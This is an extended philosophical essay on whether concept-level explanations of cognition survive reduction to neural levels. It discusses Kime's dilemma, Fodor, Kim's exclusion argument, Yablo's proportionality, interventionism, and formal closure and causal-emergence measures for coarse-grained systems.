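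Kime calls a theory stratified if it divides explanation into levels, each with its own concepts that the theory treats as indispensable. Such a theory has to relate its levels, because they concern the same person and the same brain. It also has to keep them distinct, or one level would be enough. Kime thinks no theory can do both. If the concept level maps closely onto the neural level, it collapses into the neural level and explains nothing of its own, but if it stays separate, neural evidence cannot bear on it.

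Suppose that "she recognised a dog" is true exactly when one particular pattern of firing occurs. Anyone who knows the pattern and its effects can then apparently explain what she does next without mentioning dogs. If instead nothing in her brain corresponds to the description, even roughly, no recording could confirm or refute it, and it is hard to see why we should count it as a claim about how her mind works.

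Basic-level categories are one of Kime's examples. Lakoff had hoped that an explicit mapping between language and neural networks would characterise notions such as "basic-level concept". Kime objected that these categories are patterns in what people say and do, and need not mean anything at the level of neurons. He compared Lakoff's plan to modelling the movement of water by mapping waves onto the interactions of molecules. This comparison supports his objection less than it seems to, because physicists can describe how the motions of very many molecules add up to a wave, even though no single molecule makes one. Similarly, a concept might correspond to a population code even if nothing in any single neuron corresponds to it.

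### The argument from causal powers

Kime mainly criticizes formal semantics, which represents the meanings of sentences in symbolic logic. A formal semanticist might write "all poodles are dogs" as ∀x (Px → Dx), which means that anything that is a P is also a D. Nothing about the letters P and D makes this true, so the theorist has to add a rule linking them. Kime disagrees with those who think the symbols explain how people understand language, but he doesn't object to people using such systems to build software.

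His final chapter argues against them roughly as follows.

1. Any structure that we posit to explain cognition must have causal powers, so that a different structure would have different effects on what a person thinks or does.
2. If formal symbols had these powers, they would leave no real role for context or the brain's organisation, which plainly do affect cognition.
3. The reason is that we can describe the powers of formal symbols only in formal terms, which by definition exclude context and neurons.
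4. So if formal symbols have the causal powers, formal semantics is isolated from the evidence that matters most.
5. If something else has the causal powers, formal semantics is irrelevant to explaining cognition.

The first premise is too strong as a general claim about explanation. Bechtel and Shagrir's explanation of why brainstem cells compute an integral relies on a mathematical relation, which is not a brain event that causes the cells to act. Category utility is not a brain process either. Kime dismisses non-causal accounts as of little interest to cognitive science, but he does not show that they fail to explain. He has a better case when the question is how a particular person recognised a particular dog, because the answer must include something that happened in that person.

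The second premise assumes that if one thing has causal powers over cognition, little is left for anything else to do. Kime himself rejects this assumption in an earlier chapter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that the content of a thought does not determine its effects, since two thoughts with the same content can have different effects. Kime replied that there is no reason to suppose that a thought's causal powers have only one source. This is a good reply, and it works just as well against his own second premise. Formal structure might account for some of a thought's effects and context for the rest. (Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument reaches a similar conclusion from a more careful premise, about causes that are sufficient by themselves.)

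The third premise is true of some theories. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1993), Barbara von Eckardt excluded representations from the neural level and concluded that the neural level could not explain how thoughts come to be about things. Kime rightly objects that this conclusion is true only by definition, and other theorists don't have to adopt her definition. Two descriptions can be connected even if neither contains the other's terms. For example, "the spreadsheet added the column" and "these transistors switched" have almost no vocabulary in common, yet an engineer can work out which electrical states stand for which digits. Kime similarly remarks that nobody would have expected the motion of molecules to explain heat, because the two vocabularies are so different.

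The example of heat also counts against the idea that a perfect mapping eliminates the higher level. Kime describes the limiting case as an isomorphism, an exact match between the elements and relations of the two levels, and says that the formal level then disappears as an explanation. But an exact match is symmetrical, so we cannot conclude from it alone which description is redundant. Physicists still use temperature to explain why a hot pan warms cold water, even though they have connected temperature with molecular motion. They did give up the belief that heat is a separate substance. An exact mapping for "she recognised a dog" would similarly rule out a mental cause that exists in addition to the neural one, but showing that the concept no longer explains anything would take a further argument.

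The other half of the dilemma is also too strict. Neural evidence can bear on a claim about concepts without anything close to an exact mapping. If an injury left someone unable to name animals but still able to name tools, we would learn something about how that person's categories are organised, even if nobody knew which cells did what. Kime seems to accept this, since he endorses von Eckardt's argument that theories of cognition should draw on studies of impairment. So the levels can be linked without collapsing into one, but theorists still have to say how they are linked and what the higher one explains.

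### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much like sentences in an inner language. They were arguing against connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units. One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main arguments starts from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This is easy to explain if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. If each thought were a single unstructured state, there would be no obvious reason why someone who could think one could also think the other.

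Kime accepts the regularity but denies that it is evidence for inner symbols. He first objects that the argument is circular, because theorists describe systematicity in terms of parts that combine and then conclude that only parts that combine could produce it. He also objects that the cause of a regularity can be quite different in kind from the regularity itself. Ice cream sales and the stickiness of tarmac rise together because both depend on the temperature, and neither explains the other. Fodor himself held that psychological laws are described in terms of the contents of thoughts, while the mechanism behind those laws is not. Kime asks why the mechanism behind systematicity should not also look nothing like it.

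The charge of circularity does not apply to the dog and the cat, because we can check whether people who understand one sentence also understand the other without assuming anything about how they store either. The second objection is better, but it only shows that some other explanation is possible, and Kime only sketches one. In his example, one pattern of neural activity amounts to the thought that passers-by are wearing heavy coats. Because of the geometry of the space in which this activity occurs, it is likely to be followed by activity that amounts to the thought that it is cold. This might explain how one thought leads to another without inner sentences, but not why someone who can think of the dog as chasing can also think of it as being chased.

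Fodor and Pylyshyn answer the dilemma by arguing that the world has causal structure at many levels, from quarks to galaxies, and that the scientific account of one level may be very different from the account of the next. They call a level cognitive if its states represent things in the world. A network of neurons could implement a system of symbols, as electronic circuits implement a program. The symbols and the neurons would then both have causal roles, at different levels. They also point out that the neurons might form a connectionist network even if the states that represent things do not, so discovering that the brain is a network would not show what kind of system the mind is.

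This answer contradicts Kime's second and third premises, and it seems right about what is possible. But it leaves open whether any particular brain implements such a system. Structure also doesn't clearly separate the two sides. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had often tried to implement structured representations in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. If both sides can build systems whose thoughts have parts, we can't determine which kind of system a person is from systematicity alone.

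### McDowell's two realms

John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) presents the problem more abstractly. We can explain an event by the laws of nature, as when we trace a sound to vibrations in the air. We can explain a belief by a person's reasons for it, as when someone thinks there is a visitor because the dog is barking. Kime calls these two domains the realm of law and the realm of reasons. McDowell wants to avoid two positions, which match the two sides of Kime's dilemma. "Bald naturalism" absorbs reasons into law-governed nature, and "rampant platonism" cuts them off from human animals.

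McDowell tries to connect the realms through experience. He argues that if the world merely caused our beliefs, we could not be blamed for holding them, but we would not be justified in holding them either. He concludes that experience must already involve concepts if it is to provide reasons. One objection is that experience is far more detailed than our concepts. We can see many shades of brown in a dog's coat that we have no names for. McDowell answers that we can form a concept on the spot by attending to the colour and thinking "that shade".

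Kime finds this answer unstable. He says a newly formed concept has no established connections with other concepts, so it can count as conceptual only because of how someone might use it later. If the person has already used it many times, it is an ordinary concept, and no gap remains for it to bridge. But a concept does not need a long history to have a place in reasoning. Someone who has just noticed a shade can immediately judge that it is darker than the sofa and infer that the dog's hairs will show. Kime's stronger objection is that McDowell argues for the rational link mainly by saying that without it we would have no justification.

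McDowell's best answer is his idea of second nature, the habits of thought and action that people acquire and become natural to them. On this view, it is natural for people to be guided by reasons, although the laws of nature do not describe what makes one thing a reason for another. Nature therefore includes more than the realm of law. Kime objects that we could not tell this second nature from the first by experience, so experience cannot be evidence for a separate realm. He also thinks that a realm that acts within nature but does not fit its laws leads towards dualism.

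These objections assume that the two realms are rival sets of causes. McDowell can be read more charitably as distinguishing two ways of making sense of the same life. Whether barking is a good reason to expect a visitor is a different question from what caused someone to expect one, and the answers need not compete. On this reading McDowell avoids the dilemma, but while he says that reasoning is part of human nature, he gives little help to anyone who wants to ground it in the brain.

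### Harnad and "zebra = horse & stripes"

The psychologist Stevan Harnad tried to build the connection that McDowell only describes. In 1990 he posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could mean anything to a system that relates them only to other symbols. He compared the system's task to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents the problem as an objection to purely symbolic accounts of meaning.

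*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposal as having three stages. An iconic representation preserves the form of the signal that reaches the senses, so the icon of a horse might be a roughly horse-shaped patch of activity. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from other things. Symbols appear only at the third stage, when the system attaches a name, such as "horse", to the categorical representation. These names are elementary symbols, and the system can form all its other symbols by combining them. Harnad imagined a robot that could already recognise horses and stripes and could use the string "zebra = horse & stripes" to recognise a zebra when it saw one for the first time.

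Kime thinks this proposal contradicts itself. Harnad says that introspection is unlikely to reveal the features by which we sort things, but he also wants a formal level that theorists can decompose. Kime argues that concepts built from features we cannot identify cannot be neatly decomposed. But Harnad needs only the symbols to be decomposable, not the detectors that connect them to objects. "Zebra" can be decomposed into "horse" and "stripes", and the analysis can stop there. We can see what the definition of "zebra" adds without knowing how the robot's horse detector works. Similarly, "poodle" could be a compound of "dog" and other symbols even if "dog" had no further parts at the symbolic level.

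Harnad's best reply to the dilemma is that the connection between his levels is part of the design. The shape of the word "dog" is arbitrary, but the way the system uses it also depends on icons and categories that are not. Evidence about the detectors therefore bears on the symbols, since a fault in the dog detector would lead the robot to misuse the word. The symbols can also convey a category to a system that has never met an example, which the detectors alone do not do. At least in outline, this seems to link the levels without making either redundant.

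*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's solution does not give symbols meaning, and that it does not solve the parallel problem for systems that compute with vectors either. One difficulty is that a horse detector may also respond to photographs of horses and to some ponies seen from far away. Its response alone does not determine whether the name attached to it means "horse", "horse or picture of a horse" or "horse-shaped thing".

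### Why outputs may not reveal their causes

Kime also argues, independently of the dilemma, that language and thought are outputs of the brain, and that the patterns in an output do not reveal what produced it. He bases this on the work of the neuroscientists András Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás, who from about 1980 developed a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. To catch a ball, the brain has to convert information about the ball's position into tensions in many muscles. The muscles do not act independently, so we can think of them as axes that are not at right angles to one another.

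Take just two axes, with an angle of 60° between them. Move 2 units along the first axis, then 1 unit parallel to the second, and draw an arrow from the starting point to the end. The arrow's components are (2, 1), and they serve as instructions for building it. Now measure the arrow in a different way, by dropping a perpendicular from its tip onto each axis. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so the projections are

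first axis: 2 + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5

second axis: (2 × 0.5) + 1 = 2

Mathematicians call (2, 1) the contravariant components and (2.5, 2) the covariant components. We can measure each projection without knowing the other, but we can't rebuild the arrow by using the projections as distances along the axes. Moving 2.5 units along the first axis and then 2 units parallel to the second produces an arrow that is about 3.9 units long instead of about 2.6 and points about 7° away from the original.

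To get from one list to the other, we need to know the angle between the axes. A small table of numbers called the metric tensor contains this information. For these two axes it is

g = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the components (2, 1) by g gives the projections (2.5, 2), and multiplying the projections by the inverse of g gives the components back:

first component: (4/3 × 2.5) − (2/3 × 2) = 2

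second component: (−2/3 × 2.5) + (4/3 × 2) = 1

If the axes were at right angles, the two lists would be identical, and nobody would notice if we confused them.

In Pellionisz and Llinás's theory, the cerebellum converts the projections that the senses supply into the components that the muscles need. If the conversion failed, the brain would use sensory values directly as instructions for movement, and the movement would miss its target. The theory thus offered an explanation of dysmetria, a disorder in which people misjudge the extent of their movements.

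Kime extended the theory to language. An utterance is an output, so the brain must assemble it from interdependent components. In his view, linguists who divide a sentence into independent units of meaning make the reverse of the dysmetric patient's mistake, because they treat the components of an output as if each could be measured separately. The metric tensor would be the "key" to the correct analysis, and only brain research could find it.

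The example does support part of this. The arrow with components (2, 1) on the slanted axes has components of about (2.5, 0.87) if we keep the first axis and put the second at right angles to it. Someone who sees only the arrow cannot tell which pair of axes produced it. An output may therefore be compatible with many internal processes, and the most convenient analysis of it may not match any of them.

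But Kime draws a much stronger conclusion, that patterns in language and thought are "not evidence of anything". Outputs can rule out some causes even when they cannot identify the actual one. For example, a language model that reliably picks a plural verb after "the keys to the cabinet" cannot be relying only on the nearest noun. Kime's own example of lateral inhibition also counts against him. Neighbouring cells in the eye suppress one another, which exaggerates the edges between light and dark. Kime says that scientists could hardly have discovered this without studying the cells. But the physicist Ernst Mach proposed it in the 1860s to explain the light and dark bands people see near edges, long before anyone could record from the cells.

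Kime does not quite follow his own rule, either. Near the end of the thesis, he speculates that expressions such as "big-hearted" behave like covariant tensors and that sarcastic ones such as "brave as a mouse" behave like contravariant tensors. He offers this only as an illustration, but he still uses patterns in language as a clue to the structure of concepts.

The step from movement to language is also weak. Kime reasons that language evolved later than the coordination of movement and is more complex, so it must involve at least as much interdependence. That may be true, but the interdependence need not take the same mathematical form or be captured by a single metric.

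### What became of the tensor theory

Neuroscientists have not adopted the tensor theory as their general account of the cerebellum. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, a review of the disorder the theory was meant to explain, mentions the idea of a "sensorimotor coordinate transformer" in a section on other theories of cerebellar function. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (Sternad, Park and colleagues, 2010) cites a critique by Arbib and Amari, who considered this use of tensor calculus metaphorical at best.

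Sternad and colleagues' own results bear on Kime's argument. They simulated 500 attempts by a two-jointed arm to point to a line, where any point on the line counted as a success. They scattered the hand's position evenly in all directions, so the data contained no skill. Researchers often take it as a sign of skilled control if a person's movements vary more in directions that don't affect the result than in directions that do. When Sternad and colleagues measured the forearm's angle relative to the upper arm, the first kind of variation was about 2.3 times the second. When they measured both angles from a line through the shoulders, the two were about equal, so the same data no longer showed the sign of skill.

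This supports Kime's warning that a pattern in behaviour may come from the investigator's choice of description. But Sternad and colleagues also calculated three other measures, which relate the arm's movements to their results, and two of these were the same under both descriptions. So some inferences from behaviour don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Their second point is more damaging to the tensor theory. A space has lengths and right angles only if it has a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two points. Sternad and colleagues cite evidence that human visual space and at least some aspects of movement lack a metric. If the brain's own coordinates have no metric, there is no metric tensor to serve as Kime's key.

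Vectors are still useful in research on the cerebellum. In *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025) studied Purkinje cells in marmosets, which are small monkeys. These neurons carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex. The researchers identified a direction in which each cell's electrical pulses moved the eyes. When two cells fired, their effects added as vectors. Across the population, contributions at right angles to the intended movement cancelled out. So a neuron may fire to offset another neuron's effect, with no visible result of its own. An observer who watched only the eyes would miss this activity, as Kime would expect, but the researchers found a lawful relation between the cells and the behaviour.

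Researchers also still disagree about what the cerebellum computes. Gilbert and Rasmussen (2026) propose in *Beyond synaptic plasticity* that the main computation is an unlearned effect of cells' shapes and connections. They present this as a rival to traditional models, in which learning is central. Neither this proposal nor the marmoset experiment explains how the brain produces sentences. Without the tensor theory, Kime's general caution about outputs can still be justified, but he loses his reason for saying that mathematics makes the causes of language impossible to infer.

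### The key in a brain and in a network

Kime's argument applies only to theories that give logical symbols a causal role in human thought, though his conclusions sometimes suggest a wider scope. Someone can say that a person recognised a dog without accepting that there are inner symbols or that "dog" has independent parts. Kime also says that discovering the key is an empirical matter for neuroscience. If researchers found it, they could relate people's statements to the processes that produce them, so the obstacle is as much a lack of knowledge as a flaw in the idea of levels.

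For an artificial network, much of this knowledge is already available. Anyone with a vision model's files can read every weight and calculate exactly how one layer's activations combine to produce the next layer's, which nobody can do for a human brain. Researchers can also run the network again with a single activation changed and see how that affects the label.

This weakens Kime's obstacle without removing it. In the example with two axes, we could know the angle exactly and still not know what either axis stands for, and philosophers dispute whether the axes of a neural space have meaningful labels. The weights of a vision model specify how its numbers combine, but not which combinations amount to recognising a dog. To find out, researchers usually begin with pictures that people have called dogs and look for activity that goes with them. So they still start from the patterns in human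 output that Kime distrusted, although they can test the result against the network's internal workings.

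## When a higher level explains something the lower level does not

One half of Kime's dilemma assumes that if neural activity determines whether a concept-level description is true, the description explains nothing more. Many philosophers accept that the lower level determines everything but think the higher level still explains something. Their main argument, from the 1960s and 1970s, is that very different physical states can make the same description true. Critics answer that the physical states would still be the only causes. The two sides argued mostly without an exact test for whether a group of states behaves as a unit. Mathematicians already had such a test for simple systems, and complex-systems researchers have recently extended it.

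### Multiple realisation

Some reductions are straightforward. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 2021) gives the example of the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, a sour taste indicates hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles is carbon dioxide. Each of the cooks' terms therefore matches one chemical kind, and chemistry explains why bicarbonate and hydrogen ions release carbon dioxide.

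Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that psychological terms are unlikely to match neural kinds in this way. A person and an octopus might both be in pain even though their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain is probably not one particular brain state. Putnam had co-written the 1958 paper that arranged the sciences in six levels. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) used Putnam's newer argument against the 1958 view.

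Fodor considers a law of a higher-level science, S₁ → S₂, meaning that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. Strictly reducing this law to physics would require a physical law, P₁ → P₂, and two bridge laws, one connecting S₁ with P₁ and the other S₂ with P₂. Every kind in the higher-level science would then coincide by law with a kind in physics. Fodor argues from three premises that we should not expect this.

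1. Useful generalisations often cover events whose physical descriptions have nothing in common.
2. Whether the physical descriptions have anything in common often makes no difference to whether the generalisation is true, interesting or well supported.
3. Sciences such as economics and psychology are largely in the business of finding generalisations of this sort.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of shells, passing banknotes or signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated alternatives. He suspected that psychology was similar. Brains might reach the same psychological end by various neural means, and a machine might share our psychology without any neurons.

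The first premise is empirical, and Fodor says the world could have turned out otherwise. But he thinks it is a point of logic, independent of further research, that every psychological event could be a neural event without every psychological kind being a neural kind.

A reductionist could accept the list of alternatives and treat "P₁ or P₂ or P₃" as the physical kind. Fodor replies that lists like this don't appear in laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrate, and a law that friction produces heat. It is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrate or heat.

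Jaegwon Kim turned this reply against Fodor. If a list of unlike realisers is not a scientific kind, it is hard to see how the higher-level term can be one, since it applies to exactly the same things. Kim's example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all our samples happen to be jadeite, we learn little about nephrite by testing them, so the tests don't support a law about jade. Similarly, if dog recognition in people and in vision models depends on unlike mechanisms, we might learn nothing about models from experiments on people.

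Fodor argues that unlike things can share laws, because any two things have indefinitely many properties in common and some of these might support generalisations. This shows only that shared laws are possible. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer, 2009) takes its title from a question Fodor asked while defending his view against Kim. The question is a good one because Fodor's three premises give us no reason to expect different mechanisms to obey the same higher-level law, and no way to tell when they do.

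### The exclusion argument

Suppose that a pattern of firing in a woman's brain is enough to make her say "dog". Kim asks what causal role is then left for her recognition of the dog. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) collects Kim's statements of the argument, which has roughly this form.

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. A mental state is not identical with the physical state that realises it.
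3. No event has more than one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at once.
4. Our actions are not overdetermined every time we act.
5. So mental states do not cause physical events, such as the movement of someone's lips.

Anyone who argues from multiple realisation accepts the second premise, so the argument is a problem for Putnam and Fodor in particular. Kim himself responded by reconsidering that premise.

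The exclusion argument may rule out too many causes. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, mentions the worry that all causal powers would "drain away" to the lowest level of physics, leaving neurons, like thoughts, with none. Kim's answer was that a structure can have powers that its parts lack, so exclusion arises only between two properties of the same thing. But the average firing rate of a brain region and the exact list of its firings are both properties of the same tissue. If the exact list is sufficient for what happens next, the argument excludes the average as a cause, even though neuroscientists use averages all the time.

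The third premise is the weakest. Beakley argues that Kim's examples support only a weaker principle than his conclusion needs. In one example, two assassins act separately, and if one had missed, the other would still have killed the man. A woman's recognition of a dog is not separate from the pattern that realises it. In their introduction to *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) make a similar point about explanations: a lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, but a lightning strike and climate change are not. To use the exclusion premise against mental causes, Kim has to show that a state and its realiser are rivals, and the assassin example is not evidence that they are.

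### Proportional causes

Stephen Yablo rejects the exclusion premise for states related in this way. He compares a mental state and its realiser to red and scarlet. Everything scarlet is red, but some red things are other shades. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* retells the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but nobody would conclude that its redness was irrelevant.

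In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo treats red as a logical part of scarlet, because scarlet is a more specific kind of red. One candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred with the first present and the second absent. Yablo then requires that a cause screen off anything it is part of, and that none of its own parts screen it off.

Sophie would still have pecked if the patch had been crimson, so red screens off scarlet, and scarlet fails the test. Being coloured is part of being red, but it doesn't screen off red, because she would have ignored a green patch. Red is therefore proportional to her pecking. Similarly, if the woman would still have said "dog" even if a different pattern had realised her recognition, the recognition is a better candidate than the pattern for the cause of her answer.

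The test does not always favour the more general description. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would be the proportional cause. If we want to explain the exact timing of the woman's lip movements, the exact pattern of firing may be proportional and her recognition too general.

Critics doubt that minds are related to brains as red is to scarlet. A patch cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, but *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the physical realisers of a mental state need not exclude each other in this way, and that the relation between mind and brain fails two further conditions that colours meet. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) also concludes that the comparison fails under two common theories of mental states. These objections weaken the analogy more than the test, which relies only on a claim about what would have happened if the realiser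 had been different.

Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, objects to the proportionality test itself, arguing that some mental states cause effects to which they are not proportional. For example, a driver brakes on recognising a poodle, but would have braked for any dog. Yablo's conditions count only her recognising a dog as the cause, but it is odd to deny that recognising the poodle made her brake. Tiehen prefers accounts on which mental states and their realisers don't compete. It therefore seems better to use proportionality to choose between explanations than to require it of every cause.

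### Interventions and real patterns

James Woodward's interventionist theory also conflicts with the exclusion premise. On this theory, X causes Y if an intervention that changed X, while holding other relevant variables fixed, would change Y or its probability. The theory does not limit an effect to one sufficient cause. If changing whether the woman recognises a dog would change what she says, her recognition is a cause. Her neural activity is also a cause if changing it would change what she says.

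Michael Baumgartner objected that nobody can change whether a person recognises a dog while holding all her neural activity fixed, so under the original definition her recognition causes nothing. Woodward answered that when we test whether a state has an effect, we should not hold fixed the physical state that realises it, just as nobody would test whether a room's temperature affects a thermometer while keeping the motion of every molecule the same. A critic can reply that, with this exemption, the test no longer distinguishes a mental state that causes an action from one that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exclusion Excluded* argues that the best version of interventionism makes the exclusion premise false, but with a drawback that depends on how mental and physical properties are related, which earlier discussions had neglected.

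Woodward also discusses a case in which the higher-level variable is the wrong one. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main kinds, which have different effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind we raise. A higher-level variable is a good one for explaining an outcome only if every way of bringing about a given value of that variable has the same effect on the outcome.

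Daniel Dennett questions the argument's assumption that a higher-level description must add a cause to be justified. In a 1991 paper he proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every element. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three are. These rules determine everything that happens. But some groups of five cells, called gliders, move one square diagonally every four steps, and an observer who knows this can predict the grid with far less work than applying the rules to every cell. The prediction fails if the glider hits something, so the observer gives up some accuracy to save a lot of work.

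Dennett accepts that two observers could find different patterns in the same data by making this trade differently, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. Critics think this makes reality depend too much on the observer. Hoel's complaint about methods that look for compressible structure also applies here, since a convenient summary may be causally irrelevant. Robertson and Wilson add that merely omitting detail is easy. Dropping a decimal place from every measurement gives a less detailed description but teaches us nothing about the system.

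### A closed grouping of states

These accounts share a requirement that we can state exactly for a simple system. Suppose a system is in one of four internal states and moves at random from one to the next, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. States 1 and 2 count as attending to a dog, and states 3 and 4 count as attending to a cat.

| Present state | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Total to {1,2} | Total to {3,4} |
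|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dog) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 (dog) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 (cat) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 (cat) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A grouping is closed if every state in a group has the same total probability of moving to each group. In symbols, for any two states i and j in the same group, and for every group H,

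Σ_{k in H} p(k | i) = Σ_{k in H} p(k | j)

where p(k | i) is the probability of moving from state i to state k. The grouping {1,2} and {3,4} meets this condition. Attention switches from the dog to the cat with probability 0.3 and back with probability 0.4, whatever the inner state. The same law gives longer predictions. The chance that attention is on the dog two steps after it was on the dog is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, from either state.

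States 1 and 2 differ greatly in other respects. State 1 tends to persist and never leads mostly to state 2, while state 2 seldom leads to state 1 and never to state 4. They are dissimilar realisers, but evidence about switching gathered only from state 1 will also hold for state 2. This answers Kim's objection about jade for groupings of this kind. It also partly answers Fodor's question, since different mechanisms obey the same higher-level law when their differences cancel out in the totals.

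If the second row changes to (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the totals for state 2 become 0.5 and 0.5. Attention then switches from the dog to the cat with probability 0.3 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, so closure fails and the chance of a switch no longer has a single value, just as with cholesterol. The earlier history now matters too. Three quarters of the moves from state 3 to the dog group arrive in state 1, while all of those from state 4 arrive in state 2. The chance of switching straight back to the cat is therefore 0.35 after state 3 and 0.5 after state 4, although both states count as attending to the cat. Fodor expected exceptions to higher-level laws to be explained like this, in terms of the particular realiser.

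Closed groupings are rare. There are 15 ways to divide four states into groups. Putting every state in its own group and putting all four in one group are both trivially closed. Of the other 13 groupings, only the division into {1,2} and {3,4} is closed in the original table. Requiring closure therefore rules out most of the easily defined levels that Robertson and Wilson complain about.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

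*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems with longer memories. It compares a detailed process with a coarser one made by grouping its states, and defines three ways the coarser process can be self-contained.

Informational closure concerns prediction. Writing I for mutual information, or how much one thing tells us about another, we can call the coarser process informationally closed if

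I(detailed past; coarse future) = I(coarse past; coarse future)

for every stretch of the future. Someone who has watched only the groups can then predict the groups as well as someone who has watched every state.

Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by comparing two ways of sorting histories. The first puts detailed histories together if they give the same predictions about future groups. The second does the same with histories that record only the groups. The process is causally closed if both sortings draw the same distinctions, so that any difference in the detail that helps predict future groups also shows up in the history of the groups. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure. We can use it to draw conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description leaves out nothing relevant, which is a demanding condition for brain recordings.

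Computational closure compares the simplest machines that could generate the detailed and coarse processes, where a machine is a set of internal states with rules for moving between them. The coarse process is computationally closed if we can obtain its machine by merging states of the detailed process's machine. When each group depends only on the present state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that states 1 and 3 always lead to 1 or 2 with equal chances, and states 2 and 4 always lead to 3 or 4 with equal chances. If all four states are equally likely at the start, someone who sees only whether the system is in {1,2} or {3,4} sees a series that looks like fair coin tosses. The machine for fair coin tosses has a single state, which we can get by merging all the states of the detailed machine. But someone who sees the detailed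 state knows the next group for certain.

The general definition is also more permissive than the condition on totals. For example, a system might cycle through a, b, c and d in order, with a and b in one group and c and d in the other. The system stays in the first group after a but leaves it after b, so the totals differ. But the current group and the one before it always determine the next group, so the process is informationally closed. A higher level can therefore have its own law even if that law refers to the level's past.

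One of Rosas and colleagues' examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule sometimes moves to the other chamber. The chance that the number of molecules in the left chamber rises or falls depends only on that number. With 40 molecules, about 138 billion arrangements put 20 on each side. This is a case of multiple realisation, and the law for the count is still exact because all these arrangements give the same probabilities for the next count.

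A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, is closer to a brain. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1), and the connections store several patterns in such a way that the network tends to settle into one of them. The overlap of the network's present state x with a stored pattern p is

Z = (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ) / n

which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated pattern. The input to each unit turns out to be a sum of these overlaps, with signs given by the patterns. What the network does next therefore depends only on how closely it resembles each memory, and not on which units produce the resemblance. Nobody could find this process in a single unit, but it is fully determined by the units.

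*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) explains some closed groupings by symmetry. If certain states can be swapped throughout a system without changing the probabilities, then grouping those states gives a closed process. Rosas tested this in Hopfield networks of 400 units that stored the letters G, J and R in every orientation, including mirror images. One of the symmetric groupings keeps only the evidence for each letter, regardless of its orientation. Groupings derived from the symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size.

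"The letter G at any angle" is a little like a category, since it covers many different patterns. But Rosas built the symmetry in by storing every rotation and reflection. No simple operation like rotation turns a terrier into a poodle, or each view of a dog into every other. Symmetry shows how one kind of higher level can arise, but it gives little reason to expect that "dog" is of that kind.

### Closure without causal gain

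Hoel objects that closure identifies valid summaries of a system but doesn't show that the higher level contributes anything to its causal workings. *Emergence* (2025), a survey across the sciences, finds it unclear how the three kinds of closure relate to novelty, which many regard as essential to emergence. An extreme case supports both points. If a system has eight states and each leads only to itself, dividing them into two groups of four gives a perfectly closed grouping. But each of the eight states already determines its successor with certainty, and the grouping only discards distinctions.

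Hoel's alternative is causal emergence, which occurs when causal relationships are stronger between groups than between the detailed states. One version of his measure combines determinism, which is high if each state has a predictable successor, and specificity, which is high if different states have different successors. For a system with n states,

determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty about the next state, given the present one) / log₂ n

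specificity = (uncertainty about the next state, if every present state is equally likely) / log₂ n

with uncertainty measured in bits. The score is determinism plus specificity minus 1, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| System | Score for the four states | Score for the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| The dog and cat table, before the change | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| States a and b lead to c or d at random, and c and d lead to a or b at random | 0.50 | 1.00 |

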